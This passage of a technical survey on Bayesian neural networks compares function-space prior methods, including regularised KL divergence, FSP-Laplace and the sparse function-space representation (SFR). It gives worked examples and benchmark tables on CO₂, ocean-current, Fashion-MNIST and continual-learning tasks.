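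In *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, Cinquin and Bamler (2024) object that Rudner and colleagues avoid the infinite divergence only by returning to a weight prior, which is as hard to choose as before. They keep the Gaussian process prior, linearise the network and add γM to the variance of both distributions at each of M context points. This makes the divergence finite, and its estimate converges as M grows, with an error of order 1/√M. The divergence still depends on γ. For the line at −1, 0 and 1, its lower bound is 1.7 with γ = 0.001 and 4.0 with γ = 0.00001.

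Two applications from 2026 avoid computing a divergence between functions. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) keeps the weight-space divergence and adds a penalty λR(θ) on the function, where λ sets the penalty's strength. This is equivalent to multiplying the weight prior by exp(−λR(θ)). *Functional-prior-based approaches to Bayesian PDE-constrained inversion using physics-informed neural networks* (2026) treats the outputs at chosen points as the unknowns, calculates how these outputs should change across an ensemble of networks, and uses the Jacobian to convert those changes into weight changes.

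### FSP-Laplace

Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, need no divergence, because they penalise a single function during training and get the variance from the curvature afterwards. Let C be a set of context points, K_CC the prior covariance of the function values there, and J_C the network's Jacobian there. For a prior with mean zero, the method

1. trains the network to minimise the negative log-likelihood plus ½ f(C)ᵀK_CC⁻¹f(C), with new random context points at each step,
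2. linearises the trained network and computes the posterior precision Σ⁻¹ = J_CᵀK_CC⁻¹J_C + ∑ₙ JₙᵀΛₙJₙ, and
3. inverts a low-rank version of this matrix, removing the least determined directions until the variance at every context point is at most the prior variance.

The penalty in the first step depends on the shape of the function. Suppose the prior gives the outputs at two neighbouring context points a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. The penalty is then 0.53 for outputs of 1 and 1, and 10 for outputs of 1 and −1.

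In the second step, J_CᵀK_CC⁻¹J_C replaces the usual α times the identity. For the straight line with context points −1 and 1 and the same correlation of 0.9, it gives w0 a prior variance of 0.95 and w1 a prior variance of 0.05, so the belief that the function is smooth becomes a belief that the slope is small. The line then has variance 1 at both context points, matching the Gaussian process, but 5.95 at x = 10, where the Gaussian process still gives 1. The function prior therefore needs context points wherever the network will make predictions.

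With the new prior term, the linearised variance also no longer depends on which equivalent weight setting is used. Under the usual prior and one observation at x = 1, the two-weight network w1·w2·x had slightly different linearised variances at (1, 1) and (2, 0.5). If the new prior term uses a context point at x = 1 with prior variance 1, and the noise variance is 1, the linearised variance at x = 1 is 0.5 at both settings. This is because the prior term and the GGN change in the same way when the weights are rescaled.

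The third step handles directions that do not change the output at the context points or the training inputs. These directions have zero precision, so their variance would be infinite, and rounding errors make them hard to distinguish from directions with a small positive precision. The cut-off relies on the fact that data cannot raise the variance in a linear Gaussian model. It prevents extremely wide error bars, but the variance at a new input can be too low if a removed direction affects the output there.

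### Results with and without prior knowledge

Cinquin and colleagues tested the method on two scientific problems with well-understood structure. In the first, the networks were trained on the first 70% of monthly carbon dioxide measurements at Mauna Loa from 1974 to 2024 and predicted the rest. In the second, they predicted ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico from 20 velocity measurements.

| Method | CO₂, squared error | CO₂, log-likelihood | Currents, squared error | Currents, log-likelihood |
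|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace | 8.9 | −6,015 | 0.017 | 0.28 |
| Functional variational inference | 38.4 | −13,595 | 0.018 | −35 |
| Linearised Laplace | 28.3 | −16,140 | 0.032 | −126,845 |
| Gaussian process | 35.7 | −2,124 | 0.013 | −0.51 |

FSP-Laplace had a smaller error than linearised Laplace on the carbon dioxide data. All three networks received the same periodic features, so the difference supports using the function prior.

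The log-likelihoods are weaker evidence about the variance because Cinquin and colleagues average them over posterior draws. With noise variance σ², a function variance of v lowers this average by v/(2σ²), even if v correctly describes the errors, so the score always favours narrower function distributions. They attribute the networks' low scores on the carbon dioxide data to noise estimates that were too small. On the currents data, the ordinary Laplace method also had an untuned prior.

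The advantage largely disappears without specific prior knowledge. On 11 tabular regression datasets, the average rank by log-likelihood was 1.6 for FSP-Laplace, 2.7 for linearised Laplace and 1.4 for a network trained with weight decay alone. For image classifiers, the choice of context points again determined much of the result. The last two columns give the share of images that a single uncertainty threshold correctly sorted into familiar and unfamiliar, with clothing as the unfamiliar images for digits and the reverse:

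| Method | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST log-likelihood | Sorting, trained on clothing | Sorting, trained on digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace, Japanese characters | 90.9% | −0.255 | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| FSP-Laplace, random pixels | 90.9% | −0.259 | 79.7% | 89.5% |
| Linearised Laplace, KFAC | 89.7% | −0.290 | 80.1% | 90.7% |
| Trained network alone | 90.0% | −0.281 | 79.4% | 88.9% |

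The function prior improved the log-likelihood on Fashion-MNIST with either kind of context point, but it clearly improved the sorting only when the context points were images of characters.

### A trained network as a sparse Gaussian process

In *Function-Space Parameterization of Neural Networks for Sequential Learning* (2024), Scannell, Mereu and colleagues keep the ordinary weight prior and convert the trained network into a Gaussian process with the empirical NTK as its kernel. Their sparse function-space representation (SFR) stores the information from all N training examples at M representative inputs, chosen at random from the training set.

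Let kₙ hold the kernel values between the representative inputs and training input xₙ, and let k_x hold the same values for a new input x. The method adds up

B = ∑ₙ kₙΛₙkₙᵀ

over every example, after which the examples are no longer needed. With K_Z as the kernel matrix of the representative inputs, the variance at x is

k(x, x) − k_xᵀ[K_Z⁻¹ − (K_Z + B)⁻¹]k_x

A second sum, over the first derivatives of the log-likelihood, gives the mean.

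In the straight-line example, take the two observed inputs, −1 and 1, as the representative inputs. K_Z is then twice the identity and B is four times the identity, so the formula gives a variance of (1 + x²)/3, as before. A third observation at x = 0 has kernel value 1 with both representative inputs, so it adds 1 to every entry of B. The variance becomes 1/4 + x²/3, exactly the result of recomputing from all three observations. It falls from 0.33 to 0.25 at x = 0 and from 3.33 to 3.25 at x = 3.

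Keeping a contribution from every example improves SFR's predictions. With M = 3,200 on Fashion-MNIST, SFR had a negative log-likelihood of 0.29, compared with 0.79 for a Gaussian process fitted to only 3,200 of the images. The trained network alone did better than both, at 0.23.

The same summary helps a network learn tasks in sequence after the old data are gone. While training on a new task, Scannell and colleagues penalise changes in the outputs at the old representative inputs, with weights that depend on B. They compared this with penalties on weight changes, on a task in which the network learns the ten MNIST digits a few at a time:

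| Method | Accuracy, 40 stored inputs per task | Accuracy, 200 stored inputs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on weight changes (Online-EWC) | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Variational weight posterior with stored inputs | 22.3% | 32.1% |
| Equal penalty on output changes | 87.5% | 93.7% |
| SFR | 89.2% | 94.2% |

Online-EWC stores no inputs, so its result does not depend on how many are stored. The variational method does store inputs and still forgets most of the digits, which suggests that comparing outputs, rather than storing inputs alone, reduces forgetting. Using SFR's covariance improves accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.7 points over an equally weighted penalty. The weight-space methods did much better on another benchmark, where each task rearranges the pixels of all ten digits. The variational method reached 93.1%, compared with 95.6% for SFR.

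SFR can also add new data without retraining. On a dataset of airfoil noise, an update took 0.04 seconds, while retraining took 18 seconds. Updates improved the likelihood on three regression datasets but did not improve predictions in early tests on images. Scannell and colleagues suspect that the kernel is inaccurate away from the original training data. Retraining would change the Jacobian and hence the kernel, but the update leaves both unchanged.

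### The Jacobian and the choice of inputs

Defining the prior or the summary on functions does not remove the network's weights from the calculation:

| Method | Prior | Use of the Jacobian | Inputs to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Any distribution over functions | No linearisation | Training inputs and random points |
| Rudner and colleagues | Gaussian weights in the same network | KL divergence | Context images |
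| Cinquin and Bamler | Gaussian process | Linearised network | Random points |
| FSP-Laplace | Gaussian process | Weight covariance | Random or evenly spread points |
| SFR | Gaussian weights | Kernel | Random training inputs |

Four of the five methods rely on a linearisation, so they can still miss curvature like that in the galaxy fit by Ibata and colleagues.

Choosing the inputs becomes a larger problem as the number of input variables grows. A grid with ten values per variable has 100 points for two variables and 10⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image. The 25,000 points that FSP-Laplace used to compute the covariance of its image classifiers can cover only a tiny part of that space. Cinquin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to find good function priors for such inputs. Choosing points from a related dataset works well if the unfamiliar inputs resemble that dataset, but no one can check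 this in advance for unanticipated inputs. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) also specifies its function prior through joint values at finite sets of inputs, so newer methods have not removed the need to choose inputs.

### Kernels that depend on the data

Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, object that Gaussian process priors reduce Bayesian deep learning to approximate Gaussian process inference. The two scientific tests of FSP-Laplace give mixed evidence on this. On the carbon dioxide data, the network had a quarter of the Gaussian process's squared error, though it also had the extra periodic features. On the ocean currents, it had about 30% more error. Instead of using a Gaussian process prior, Rochussen and Fortuin learn a Gaussian prior over the weights from many related datasets. With only a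 few datasets, the learned prior can overfit them, which they address by fixing the prior for some of the weights.

A similar concern applies to very wide networks with ordinary weight priors. As the width n grows, their prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process whose kernel the training data cannot change. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, study the rare functions that this limit ignores. At a finite set of inputs, the prior probability of outputs close to h, after division by √n, is roughly exp(−nI(h)), where

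I(h) = min over κ of [½ hᵀκ⁻¹h + c(κ)]

Here κ is a possible kernel matrix for the last hidden layer, and c(κ) measures how unlikely random weights are to produce it. At the usual kernel κ₀, c(κ) is zero.

Training data add a second reason to prefer some kernels. With squared error, the kernel that dominates the posterior minimises

c(κ) + ½ yᵀ(κ_DD + I)⁻¹y

where κ_DD is the part of κ for the training inputs and y contains the targets. Take one training example with y = 2 and κ₀ = 1. The second term is 1 at κ = 1 and 0.5 at κ = 3, so a larger kernel fits the target better. Since c is at its minimum at κ₀, a small increase in κ has almost no cost but still improves the fit. Papagiannouli and colleagues prove that the best kernel differs from κ₀ whenever the targets are not all zero. The targets can thus affect the variance through the kernel.

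The proof multiplies the training loss by n, so the data have more influence as the network widens. Without that factor, the posterior of a very wide network approaches that of a Gaussian process with the kernel κ₀. In numerical tests on networks with one hidden layer, the theory accurately described those of moderate width, including output distributions with non-Gaussian tails.
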